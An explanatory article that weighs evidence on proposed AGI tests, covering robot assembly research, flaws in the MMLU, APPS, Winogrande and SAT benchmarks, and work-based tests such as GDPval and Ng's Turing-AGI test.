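By early December 2026, nobody had publicly shown a robot building a scale model, a complete computer or any other large kit from the instructions sold with it. Robots had assembled a full-size chair that used magnets instead of screws, pushed memory modules into a motherboard and copied small Lego structures. Each of these tasks requires some of the skills needed to build the model Ferrari, but the strongest results came from robots that had trained on the products they were assembling.

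### From programmed arms to vision-language-action models

Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has specified for one product. An arm in a car plant may weld the same joint thousands of times a week, and it can do nothing else until someone reprograms it.

In 2018, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had two robot arms assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes. Software located the parts with a camera and worked out how to move the arms without collisions, but the researchers had programmed the order of the steps. The robots didn't use IKEA's manual, and someone would have had to program new steps for a different chair.

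A vision-language-action model replaces most of this programming with learning. It is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned to connect pictures with text, and add a second network that generates movements. Someone then controls the robot remotely through a task hundreds of times, and the developers train the model on the recordings, as the designer of a set of robot challenges explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

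In flow matching, a common training method, developers mix recorded movements with random noise, and the network learns which way to change the mixture to get back to the recording. When the robot is working, the network starts from pure noise and makes several small corrections to turn it into movements that suit the current images and instruction.

*FurnitureVLA* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a model of this kind to control two arms. The model produces 50 movements at a time, each consisting of 14 numbers for the position, angle and grip of both hands. The robot carries out the first 10 or 25, takes new pictures and plans again. If a table leg has slipped, the new plan starts from where the leg is now.

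The same network can in principle do a different job when someone changes the instruction, but developers still fine-tune it, training it further on recordings of the particular job. Ma and colleagues built on π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 failed all 300 of its simulated attempts at three pieces of furniture. A judge therefore can't infer that a robot has general ability just because it runs on a vision-language-action model.

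### Furniture with magnets for screws

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 survey for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain placed furniture assembly in their lowest category, "early research stage". They asked whether a robot could build an IKEA dressing table it had not trained on within four times the time a person would need. The closest they found was a robot at Berkeley that held planks in position while a person drove the screws. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

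Ma and colleagues got much further by July. Their two-armed robot built IKEA's LACK side table, which has four subtasks, in 11 of 15 attempts. It built the IVAR chair, which has seven subtasks and takes about two and a half minutes, in 6 of 15. With simulated practice added to its training data, the robot built the table in 14 of 15 attempts, though a difference of three tables could be due to chance.

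Their main improvement was having the model estimate its own progress. People divided each job into subtasks and wrote an instruction for each. Along with its movements, the model outputs a number that rises from 0 to 1 during a subtask, and when the number passes 0.95, the software moves on to the next instruction. When the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on the whole job with a single instruction, it never finished assembling the real chair.

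The robot worked without help once it had started, but the task had been made easier. The parts began within 3 cm of fixed positions, and Ma and colleagues replaced the screws with magnets, which pull a joint together once the parts are about 1 cm apart. In simulation, success averaged 80% over the three pieces of furniture at the normal tolerance for joining parts, 65% at half of it and 18% at a quarter, where small parts had to be within 2.5 mm. Many of the Ferrari's parts need a closer fit than 2.5 mm.

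When the researchers tested the table's subtasks separately, the real robot completed each one at least 93% of the time. At 93% each, four subtasks in a row would succeed 75% of the time, close to the 73% the robot managed. At the same rate, 100 stages in a row would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. The robot did correct some of its own mistakes, for instance by letting go of the chair's seat and taking a better grip. Ma and colleagues think it learned this from similar corrections in the human demonstrations.

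### Computer parts with a tight fit

The best evidence on precision that includes success counts comes from a different robot. In *Facet-0*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on five computer-assembly jobs with clearances of 0.1 to 0.3 mm, with 20 attempts at each. It installed the memory 19 times, the disk 19, the processor 17 and the graphics card 17, and closed the lever that locks the processor in place 10 times. Overall, it succeeded in 82 of 100 attempts, compared with 15 for the best rival system and 10 for π0.5. Deng and colleagues had trained all the systems on the same recordings.

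Their model differs from most others in its use of force. In the last millimetre, a part sliding into place and a jammed part can look the same to a camera, but they exert different forces on the robot's wrist. The model receives recent force readings and predicts the forces its next movements will cause. During further training, the developers rewarded it for completing each step and penalised it for pushing too hard. When they removed the force readings, predictions and penalty, success with the memory fell from 95% to 45%.

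People and special equipment made the task easier here too. An automatic feeder delivered the parts and a fixture held the computer's case, though its position varied. The model trained on about 1,000 hours of people and robots installing the same four kinds of component, then had extra practice on the test robot. After ten new demonstrations and three more hours of training, the robot installed a memory module it had not seen before in 9 of 20 attempts, while its rivals succeeded at most once in 20. The model Ferrari, however, does not come with demonstrations of how to assemble it.

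Deng and colleagues scored the five jobs separately. If the robot had to do all five in a row, and success at one did not affect the next, it would complete them all about a third of the time. The computer still would not work, because nobody would have connected the cables. Rivière and Denain found in February that no robot had attempted to wire up a PC inside its case.

All these figures come from researchers testing their own systems. *RoCo Challenge at AAAI 2026* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a contest earlier in the year, in which more than 60 teams tried to assemble part of a gearbox. Two of the organisers also worked on the computer-assembly robot. The finalists had over 300 demonstrations to train on and several hours to set up on a real two-armed robot, which had to put three gears onto three pins. The highest score for doing this from scratch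 was 0.139 out of 1. The overall winner did better at removing a wrong gear and fitting the right one, scoring 0.625. The team with the best simulation score got zero on the real robot.

The finalists had little time to set up, so their scores probably understate what their methods could do. But a system that needs weeks of tuning for one product is poor evidence of general ability.

### Following instructions

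A robot that builds the car has to work out the steps from the manual. Neither earlier robot did this, since people gave the furniture robot its steps and the computer robot had learned a set routine for each part. *AssemblyBench*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, tests this skill on 2,789 virtual objects, such as pumps and motors, which take 2 to 20 steps to assemble. Their model receives a diagram and a sentence for each step, and the exact 3D shape of every part. It has to match parts to steps and predict the path each part should follow.

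When the researchers ran these paths in a physics simulator, about 33% of the assemblies succeeded, against about 3% for an earlier method. Most attempts failed even though the simulation didn't require a robot to hold the parts and the objects took an average of only 6.7 steps. The manuals were also simpler than the Ferrari's, since each step added exactly one part.

Generalist AI's Lego robot copies a three-brick structure that a person has built, which is simpler than following a manual. The company counts 99,840 possible structures using bricks in four colours. That is too many to practise one by one, so the robot's copying is decent evidence that it is not replaying a stored routine. But the company gives no success rate, and the bricks are all the same size and shape.

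Software can also plan the whole assembly from the shapes of the parts. *Fabrica* (Tian et al., 2025) reports 80% success in the real world for a two-armed system that used no human demonstrations. The system plans the order of assembly, how to grip each part and which custom fixtures will hold the parts in place. But it needs an exact digital model of each part, and the Ferrari's instructions contain only text and photographs.

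Using a general language model to read the manual and direct the robot has so far worked less well than one might expect. Ma and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra look at images once a second and decide when each furniture subtask was complete. Average success in simulation was 6%, against 80% when the robot's own model tracked progress. Anthropic found that putting a language model in charge of a vision-language-action model still reduces performance somewhat on tasks the robot can already do, though only slightly with the best language models. The strongest language models helped on tasks the robot could not do alone. That result is more relevant to the Ferrari, because no robot can build it alone yet.

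### Screws, cables and company claims

Neither the furniture robot nor the computer robot drove a screw, and the Ferrari needs about 200. The evidence on driving screws comes mostly from companies. Nvidia says that the manufacturer Foxconn uses its software with wheeled humanoids that do "force-controlled screw fastening" in factories, but gives no count. Xiaomi reports that a robot with touch sensors worked on a car assembly line for three hours, finishing both sides of the job 90.2% of the time in a 76-second cycle. At that pace it would have completed about 140 cycles, which makes this a substantial test of one repeated job.

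Robots also fall short in handling flexible cables. According to Rivière and Denain, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer and unplugged them. The battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots attach connectors on flexible cables with 99% reliability at human speed. The sockets in both cases are easy to reach, whereas the Ferrari's builder has to route twelve thin wires around parts already in place.

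Physical Intelligence's robots can turn a key in a lock using cameras alone, without force sensing. Success averaged about 52% across this and the other challenges in the same set. The robot also turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which Rivière and Denain take as a sign that it had trained on that particular lock. A viewer could not learn either fact from a video of a successful attempt, so such a video is weaker evidence than a count of trials.

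Nvidia has also let AI agents do the training. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals AI robots that taught themselves to install GPUs into motherboards* describes eight copies of the coding agent Codex controlling a fleet of robots that learn to fit a graphics card, sort metal pins and cut zip ties. A single agent took nearly five hours to master a task, while eight took about two, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help*. If this method works widely, a robot building the model Ferrari might need no human demonstrations, because it could practise on its own. It would still need spare kits, since it can't practise cutting a lead or gluing a panel on the same part twice.

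The nearest thing to a large commercial build by robots comes from Nvidia and Foxconn (formally Hon Hai). Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) reports the companies' statement that robots have made critical steps in assembling a large AI computer more reliable. In its summary of the project, Nvidia gives some of the credit to "good old-fashioned engineering". A production line designed around one product would not show the general robotic capabilities that the Metaculus criterion requires.

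Assembly is also easier when the product is designed around the robot. *Robot, make me a chair* (Zewe, 2026) describes an MIT system that designs a chair from a typed request and then builds it. It can do this because every chair is made from the same two types of reusable part, whereas the Ferrari has hundreds of different parts.

### The results against the demands of the kit

| Demand of the car kit | Closest result | Success | What made it easier |
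|---|---|---|---|
| More than 600 steps in order | Ma and colleagues: chair, 7 subtasks | 6 of 15 | Magnets for screws; people wrote the steps |
| Tight fits | Deng and colleagues: five computer jobs | 82 of 100 | Trained on the same jobs; feeder and fixture |
| About 200 screws of many types | Nvidia: Foxconn's factory robots | No count | Factory setting |
| Flexible leads | CATL's battery connectors | 99%, by the company's account | One repeated job |
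| Working from a manual | Li and colleagues: virtual objects, 6.7 steps on average | About 33% | Simulation; exact shapes supplied |
| Repairing mistakes | Deng and colleagues: installing a disk | Recovered from 81% of failures | One familiar job |
| Parts not seen in training | Deng and colleagues: new memory module | 9 of 20 | Ten demonstrations and three hours of training |
| Cutting, gluing and applying decals | Tom's Hardware: cutting zip ties | Video only | No glue or decals |

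Robots have separately met two of these demands, making tight fits and recovering from many failed insertions, at least on products they had trained on. If the companies' figures are right, they have probably done the same for fastening and handling flexible leads. No physical robot in the table has worked from a printed manual, chosen between nearly identical screws or floated a wet decal into place.

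The most important requirement is staying precise throughout a long build. The chair robot carried out seven subtasks in a row but needed to be accurate only to about a centimetre. The computer robot was accurate to a fraction of a millimetre, but each of its jobs was short. It has a one-in-three chance of completing all five jobs, which contain 23 smaller steps, so it fails at about one step in 21, counting only failures it can't repair. To have an even chance of finishing a 1,000-operation car, a robot would have to fail at only about one operation in 1,400, or about 70 times less often. The real gap may be smaller, because many of the car's parts are easier to fit than a processor, but the car is also harder in one way, because nobody will hand the robot the parts in the right order.

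Robots can already work for long periods. Rivière and Denain report that one from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, and 99.4% came out well. The roughly five badly folded napkins didn't affect the others, but five uncorrected mistakes in assembling the model car could easily ruin it.

New models may close the gap faster than these figures suggest. π0.5 dates from 2025, and Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind both announced newer models in April 2026. Nvidia has previewed GR00T N2, a "world action model", which predicts how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move. The Robot Report says it can succeed at new tasks in new places more than twice as often as leading vision-language-action models. However, Nvidia's previous model, GR00T N1.7, succeeded in only 4 of 100 attempts at the computer jobs, so doubling its rate would raise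 it to only 8 in 100.

### A forecast on building a computer

Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* covers a task between these experiments and the Ferrari. In June 2026 the estimate was 13 August 2030, but it came from only 19 forecasters, so a few new forecasts could move the date a lot.

According to the page, forecasters expect delays because the robot must handle several components at once with millimetre precision. They expect standardised parts and the April models from Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind to speed up progress. The June estimate predates the computer-assembly robot that Deng and colleagues presented in September. That robot's results cover much of the fitting but none of the wiring, so they are a modest reason to expect an earlier date.

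Robots could assemble the model Ferrari before they assemble a desktop computer, even though the computer is a much shorter build. The computer question requires robots that people can buy. The strong question needs only one success and allows a laboratory prototype with any number of arms, so a determined research group might build the car with a machine that no company would sell.

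## Checking the exam and coding thresholds

Four of the Metaculus criteria are written tests with a numerical pass mark. None requires a robot or a panel of judges, and anyone with the questions and access to a system can run most of them. The table shows their status in late 2026.

| Test | Threshold | Human score | First reported score above it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (strong question) | 90% average | About 90% for experts, by estimate | Gemini Ultra, 2023 | The model voted among 32 answers |
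| APPS, interview level (strong question) | 90%, one program per problem | None established | None known | Leading developers rarely run it |
| Winogrande (weak question) | 90% | 94% | A specially trained T5, 2020 | It had practised on this test |
| SAT mathematics (weak question) | 75th percentile | 75th percentile by definition | GPT-4, 2023 | It did not work from page images alone |

### MMLU: an exam in 57 subjects

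Students gathered the 15,908 multiple-choice questions in the exam now known as MMLU from free online sources, such as practice papers for American medical licensing. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) includes a law question about an encyclopedia salesman who ignores a "No salesmen" sign and drives up to a hermit's house. An explosive charge under the driveway injures him. The candidate must decide whether he can recover damages, and the correct answer is that he can if the hermit was responsible for the charge.

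Every question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. In the original procedure, the prompt contains up to five solved examples followed by the question, and the scorer takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. Developers now usually let a model write out its reasoning before answering, which the Metaculus wording doesn't forbid.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no special training, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at 89.8% by combining the scores of candidates at the 95th percentile of real exams, about 87% for medical licensing, with educated guesses for subjects that had no such data. Barnett's 90% threshold is therefore close to the estimated result of sending a different top candidate to each exam, and no single person could be expected to reach it.

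The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% in 2020. Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the first announced score above the threshold. For that score, the model wrote 32 answers to each question and gave the most common one when enough of them agreed. With the standard five examples and a single answer, it scored 83.7%. Choosing answers this way seems fair under the Metaculus wording, because the model did it without seeing the answer key. OpenAI's o1-preview passed 90% with single answers in September 2024.

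A judge should also check how the developer calculated the average. Professional law accounts for 1,534 of about 14,000 test questions, nine times as many as virology. A model that scores 72% in professional law and 92% in every other subject would average 91.6% over the 57 subjects, but 89.8% over all the questions. The older wording, as copied by the forecasting site Mantic, refers to "mean accuracy across all tasks", which most naturally means the average over subjects. Developers often publish one figure without saying which average it is.

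### Wrong answers in the MMLU key

Some of the official answers are wrong. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject for *Are We Done with MMLU?* They estimate that 6.49% of the questions in the whole exam are faulty, and published the checked questions as MMLU-Redux. The official answer to one virology question is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there.

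The table's last column gives the highest score that a candidate who always chose the right answer could get, even with luck on the unclear questions.

| Subject | Faulty questions per 100 | With the wrong answer in the key | Best possible honest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 | 67% |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | 3 | 97% |
| College chemistry | 25 | 21 | 79% |
| Professional law | 18 | 2 | 98% |
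| Human sexuality | 17 | 2 | 98% |

A 90% average is still possible despite these faults, since a candidate who got every faulty question wrong and every other question right would score 93.5%. But the faults made it practically impossible to meet the strong question's former minimum of 75% in every subject.

Suppose a model scores 93% in 56 subjects. In virology, it answers 40 of the 43 sound questions correctly, which is also 93%. It gets no credit on the 33 questions with a wrong key, because it gives the right answer, and it gets credit on 15 of the other 24 faulty questions. Its virology score is (40 + 0 + 15)/100 = 55%. Its overall average is (56 × 93 + 55)/57 = 92.3%, which is above 90%, but its virology score is 20 points below the 75% minimum, even though it knows virology as well as the other subjects.

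Real models show the same pattern. The ten that Gema and colleagues compared scored 55% to 60% on virology as published, and 86% to 93% on only the sound questions. The experts checked only 100 of the 166 virology questions, but even allowing for sampling error, the best honest score for the full subject is unlikely to exceed about 73%.

To reach 75% on the checked questions, a model would have to match the key on at least eight questions where the key is wrong. The most likely way to do that is to have memorised the key. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, and they suspect memorisation is the reason. So the old minimum could have excluded a model that answered correctly and admitted one that had memorised the key. Metaculus would have done better to apply the minimum to the corrected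 questions than to drop it.

### APPS: one program, every test case

APPS is a set of 10,000 programming problems, mostly from websites where programmers practise and compete. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into introductory, interview and competition levels. The 3,000 test problems at the interview level are like those companies give job applicants, and often involve data structures such as trees and graphs.

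In one of the simpler APPS problems, the program must count how many substrings of a string of digits are even numbers. For 1234 the answer is 6: 2, 12, 4, 34, 234 and 1234. A good programmer notices that a substring is even whenever its last digit is even. The 2 is the second digit, so two substrings end there, and the 4 is the fourth, so four end there. The program can therefore just add up the positions of the even digits.

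Software runs each submitted program on an average of about 21 test cases per problem, and the program must pass them all to count as a solution. This rule greatly lowers scores. GPT-Neo, one of the best models that Hendrycks and colleagues tried, passed 9.85% of the test cases for interview-level problems but solved only 0.57% of the problems.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that OpenAI's *Codex* solved about 4% of introductory problems with one program each, 10% with the best of five and 25% with the best of a thousand. Barnett's "top-1" rule excludes the last two figures. A system that writes many programs, tests them itself and submits one should still qualify, because it chooses without seeing the hidden test cases.

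People have solved all of these problems, and the set includes over 230,000 human-written solutions. But different people wrote them, so they don't show what any one programmer would score with a single try at each of 3,000 problems, and no human result supports the 90% threshold.

It also seems to have no recent machine result. *MapCoder* (2024) still used APPS to compare methods, testing a team of cooperating language-model agents at all three levels. *Proving the Coding Interview* (2025) adapted the problems into a test of writing programs with mathematical proofs of correctness. Developers of the leading models seldom publish a top-1 score for the interview level, so Ånestrand's February 2025 review still relied on GPT-4's 22%.

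Results on harder problems suggest that current systems would do far better. The APPS competition level is modelled on contests such as the collegiate programming championships, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that its models had solved all 12 problems at the world finals, 11 of them on the first submission. A system that can do this should solve most interview questions easily.

An AI could still miss the coding threshold because of faults in the tests. Suppose it writes a correct program for 95% of the problems, but the test cases wrongly reject 6% of those programs. Its score would be 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3%, which is below the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that no such rejections occur, because the problems came from websites whose many users would have noticed them. That assumption is reasonable for the original websites but less certain for a copy that runs the tests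 with its own software. For example, a problem with several correct answers needs a checker that accepts all of them, and the copy may not have one.

The tests also make the opposite error of accepting wrong programs. About a third of all APPS test problems have only two or three test cases. If the only possible outputs are "YES" and "NO", a program that guesses will pass two cases a quarter of the time, but 20 cases only about once in a million tries. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand the 12 two-case problems that GPT-Neo had apparently solved, and found that eight of the programs were wrong. They point out that eight errors in nearly 900 such problems is under 1%. This suggests that wrongly accepted programs add little to the overall score of a model that fails almost every problem, but it doesn't show how often the tests would miss a strong model's subtler mistakes.

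Contamination is also hard to rule out, because the problems and many solutions have been public for years. Hendrycks and colleagues thought memorisation could not explain all of a model's success, because scores fell as problems got harder. But easy problems may also have more copies online, which would weaken this evidence. To test whether a system can program at this level, a judge should commission a few hundred new interview problems with thorough tests, even though Metaculus specifies the old ones.

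### Winogrande: common sense or word association

In a Winogrande problem, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, and the candidate has to name the one who had less time to get ready for school. If "less" becomes "more", the answer changes from Robert to Samuel. Researchers call the two versions twins. They guard against tricks, because a candidate that relies on a clue unrelated to the changed word, such as which name comes first, will give the same answer both times and get one wrong.

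For *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues paid online workers to write twin problems, then used software to remove those that a simple statistical classifier could solve from patterns in the wording. About 12,000 of the 44,000 problems remained. People scored 94% and the best model scored 79.1%, while guessing would score 50%.

A model crossed 90% on Winogrande in 2020, the year Anthony asked his question. *UnifiedQA* (2020) lists 90.3% for T5, a Google language model, after training on Winogrande's own practice problems. General models, which were not specialized for the test, took longer to reach 90%. GPT-3 scored 77.7% and GPT-4 87.5%. Google reported 90.9% for PaLM 2 in May 2023.

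According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick credited GPT-3 with meeting the Winograd criterion. He was right that AI had met the threshold by 2026, but GPT-3 had not. It scored 88.3% on the original Winograd sentences and was also below 90% on Winogrande.

The bigger problem is that many of these sentences don't require common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tree that crashes through a roof, after which the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees, so word association is enough to work out what "it" means. Such associations give away the answers to 37 of the 273 original sentences. Winogrande has similar flaws despite its filter. In one problem, the solver must decide whether tables or tablecloths were square, but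 the sentence has already mentioned "square tablecloths". The filter also often removed only one of a pair of twin problems, leaving 56% of the remaining problems without a partner, by Kocijan and colleagues' count.

Scoring twins together exposes the shortcuts. In *Back to Square One* (2021), an older model called ALBERT, which had not been trained on such problems, got 56% of single sentences right but both twins right in only 17% of pairs. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs. ALBERT did worse because it tended to give both twins the same answer.

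In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded the Winogrande problems so that the blank came at the end. All the models they tested did worse, and Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%. They found that memorisation had little effect on the scores, so the models probably depended on the phrasing. But part of the drop may come from the scoring, because they used the probability a model gave to the words after the blank for the original sentences, and to the answer itself for the reworded ones. None of the models was among the strongest of 2025, so current ones may not lose eight points.

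A judge can avoid most of these problems by using only complete twin pairs, giving credit for a pair only when both answers are right, and rewording some of the pairs. The weak question allows this because it names Winogrande only as an example.

### SAT mathematics from images

From 2016, the mathematics section of the SAT had 58 questions and was scored from 200 to 800. A typical question showed a scatter plot with a straight line through it and asked what the slope meant.

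OpenAI reported a score of 700 for GPT-4 in March 2023, around the 89th percentile, and 590 for the earlier GPT-3.5, just under the pass mark of about 600. GPT-4's score was high enough, and Mollick counts this criterion among those it has met. But Anthony's wording requires the system to work from images of the pages alone, and OpenAI supplied the questions as text, adding images only where a question needed them.

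In 2020 this made the test much harder, since a system had to read formulas, axes and small print before it could do any mathematics. Leading models now read scanned pages routinely, so the format is unlikely to stop them, and a judge can check by giving a model a photographed paper. Anthony's limit on SAT papers in the training data is harder to check.

### What a high score was meant to show

In 2020 it was reasonable to treat these tests as signs of general ability, because they covered a wide range of subjects, people needed years of study to do well on some of them, and machines did badly. Hendrycks and colleagues, who designed MMLU, expected that a model would have to be "well-rounded" to succeed and that the exam would be an "enduring and informative goalpost". Gemini Ultra reached 90% on it just over three years later.

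In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original Winograd sentences, that the Winograd Schema Challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding unsolved. Davis and his co-authors, led by Kocijan, later agreed. By 2022, systems could pick the right noun but often not the right explanation for their choice. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) similarly concludes that the successful systems had not shown common sense or an ability to do other language tasks.

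Critics similarly say the exam rewards knowing facts rather than being able to use them. GPT-3, for example, could recite the order of arithmetic operations but gave (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. It was also a poor judge of its own accuracy, which an exam score doesn't show because confident and hesitant wrong answers get the same mark.

The main reply is that no narrow trick works on so many subjects at once. The software researcher Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did as well as a well-educated teenager, or better, on almost any short intellectual task. This reply is strong against the argument from pattern-matching. T5 needed special training to reach 90% on Winogrande and could do little else, so its score showed only a narrow skill, as Deep Blue's chess did. A general model that passes the exam, reads the SAT paper and solves new contest problems is much harder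 to explain as a collection of shortcuts.

But Matuschak's description also includes the word "amnesiac". All four tests consist of short, separate questions, and a system can forget each one before it starts the next. A system could get a perfect score on all of them and still be unable to learn a colleague's preferences over a month, or to notice on Friday that Monday's plan has gone wrong. A low score is more informative. If a system in 2026 got only 60% on the corrected exam questions, its developers would struggle to argue that it matched educated people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

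## Tests that ask for work and everyday tasks

Work requires the memory that those written tests leave out. Since at least 2005, researchers and entrepreneurs have proposed judging AI by whether it can hold a job, run a business or cope in a stranger's kitchen. Most of these proposals are a few sentences in an essay or interview and lack the details a judge would need. More recently, researchers have measured how much paid work AI can do. Leading systems in 2026 matched or beat experienced professionals most of the time by one measure and failed every task by another.

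### A kitchen, a degree and a job

In a 2010 interview with Fast Company, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that a computer could make a cup of coffee in a house it had never seen. Others turned his remark into the coffee test. To pass, a robot must enter an average American home, find the coffee machine, coffee, a mug and water, work out what the buttons do, and brew a cup.

The hardest part of Wozniak's coffee test is working in an unfamiliar house. In January 2024 the robotics company Figure showed a humanoid robot putting a capsule into a coffee machine and pressing the button after training on ten hours of video, but the machine and capsule were right in front of it. Wozniak didn't specify how many homes the robot must visit. A robot might manage a capsule machine on the counter but fail with a stovetop pot in a cupboard, so a judge should pick several homes that the developer has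 never seen. Even then, the test covers only one chore, and a company determined to pass could train a robot on little else.

Ben Goertzel suggested the robot college student test in *New Scientist* in 2012. A robot enrols at a human university, takes classes in the same way as other students, and passes by earning a degree. Language models can already pass many university exams, but a student also has to build on last year's courses and finish long projects. The test's weakness is that it takes years. A model that enrolled in autumn 2023 would graduate in 2027, several generations out of date. If its developer upgraded it every year, it would be unclear which system had earned the degree. The difficulty also depends on the university, since a distance-learning course with online exams doesn't need a robot.

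Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford University, proposed the employment test in a 2005 essay, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The test tracks progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably, so it can show gradual improvement, unlike a test that requires a robot to earn a degree. But Nilsson didn't say what fraction would count as human-level, and the fraction depends on whether one counts occupations, workers or wages. He recognized that engineers could raise it by building a separate machine for each job, and argued instead for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

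### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "modern Turing test" in 2023. Someone gives an AI $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to research what sells, design a product, negotiate with a manufacturer, write the listing and run the advertising. People could handle legal formalities such as opening a bank account. Suleyman wanted to detect what he called "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI at which AI can achieve complicated goals with little supervision.

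Luck could easily decide the result. A system that staked all $100,000 on one fair bet with a tenfold payout would reach $1 million 10% of the time. If a developer ran 20 copies, each with its own stake, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. Restricting the AI to selling products rules out gambling, but a product can still sell well for reasons its seller didn't foresee. A judge should therefore register the number of runs in advance and use the average return over all of them, because fair bets earn nothing on average.

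A failure would be just as hard to interpret, because very few skilled shopkeepers could multiply their money by ten in a few months. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick set an easier version, asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business, among other ambitious tasks. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Mollick called the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning it is far better at some things than at others.

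### Gary Marcus's lists and bets

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models, has offered to put money on his tests. In an open letter to Elon Musk in May 2022, he listed five things that he thought AI would not be able to do in 2029:

1. Watch a film and explain what is going on, including the characters' motives.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.
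3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description by someone who isn't an expert.
5. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus offered to bet $100,000 and to concede if AI managed three of the five. Musk didn't take the bet.

AI needs to do only three of Marcus's five tasks to win, so it could win without cooking, and in October 2024 forecasters on Metaculus seemed to expect this. They gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the tasks before 2030. But when Barnett asked about cooking alone, in *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, the community estimate from 296 forecasters was 27%. The three-task threshold therefore makes the list mainly a test of work on a computer.

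In December 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI wouldn't be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The loser will give money to charity. This list has no physical task. It adds some ordinary professional work, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases, but also Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. Without those last three, only seven tasks remain, so Brundage can win only if AI does at least one thing that hardly any human can. A win for Marcus therefore wouldn't show that AI is below human level.

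### Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposed a test that a judge could run within about a week. The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. The judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it beforehand. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

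The secrecy is meant to stop developers from preparing for the test, since Ng thinks they tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of questions. The format also requires a candidate to learn on the job. Using the computer is probably no longer the main obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software. But those tasks took about 40 minutes each, while Ng's test involves several days of training and feedback.

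The test only requires a job that the developer couldn't have rehearsed in detail. A reader in the forum thread *The Batch* wondered whether any task designed by a human could be novel enough to stop an AI from relying on known patterns. The task doesn't have to be that novel, since a new call-centre worker also relies on familiar patterns, such as how to calm an angry customer.

More seriously, Ng doesn't say how many jobs the judge should set or how to choose them. A system that could do 80% of such jobs would have an 80% chance of passing one drawn at random, but only an 11% chance of passing ten in a row. A judge who wanted the AI to fail could also look for a job that suits it badly. Ng writes that it would be good if every system fell short, because that would deflate the hype about AGI. Drawing several jobs at random from a list of occupations, and having professionals do the same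 work, would make it harder for the judge to bias the result.

### GDPval: comparing work with a professional's

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test of professional tasks. It covers 44 occupations, mostly computer-based, in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which take an expert about seven hours on average. In one task, described in Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?*, the AI acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a quote for a client from a price spreadsheet. The quote has to meet World Health Organization standards, which the AI must find online.

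Another professional from the same occupation then compares the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%, which is some reassurance that OpenAI's test doesn't favor its own models. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

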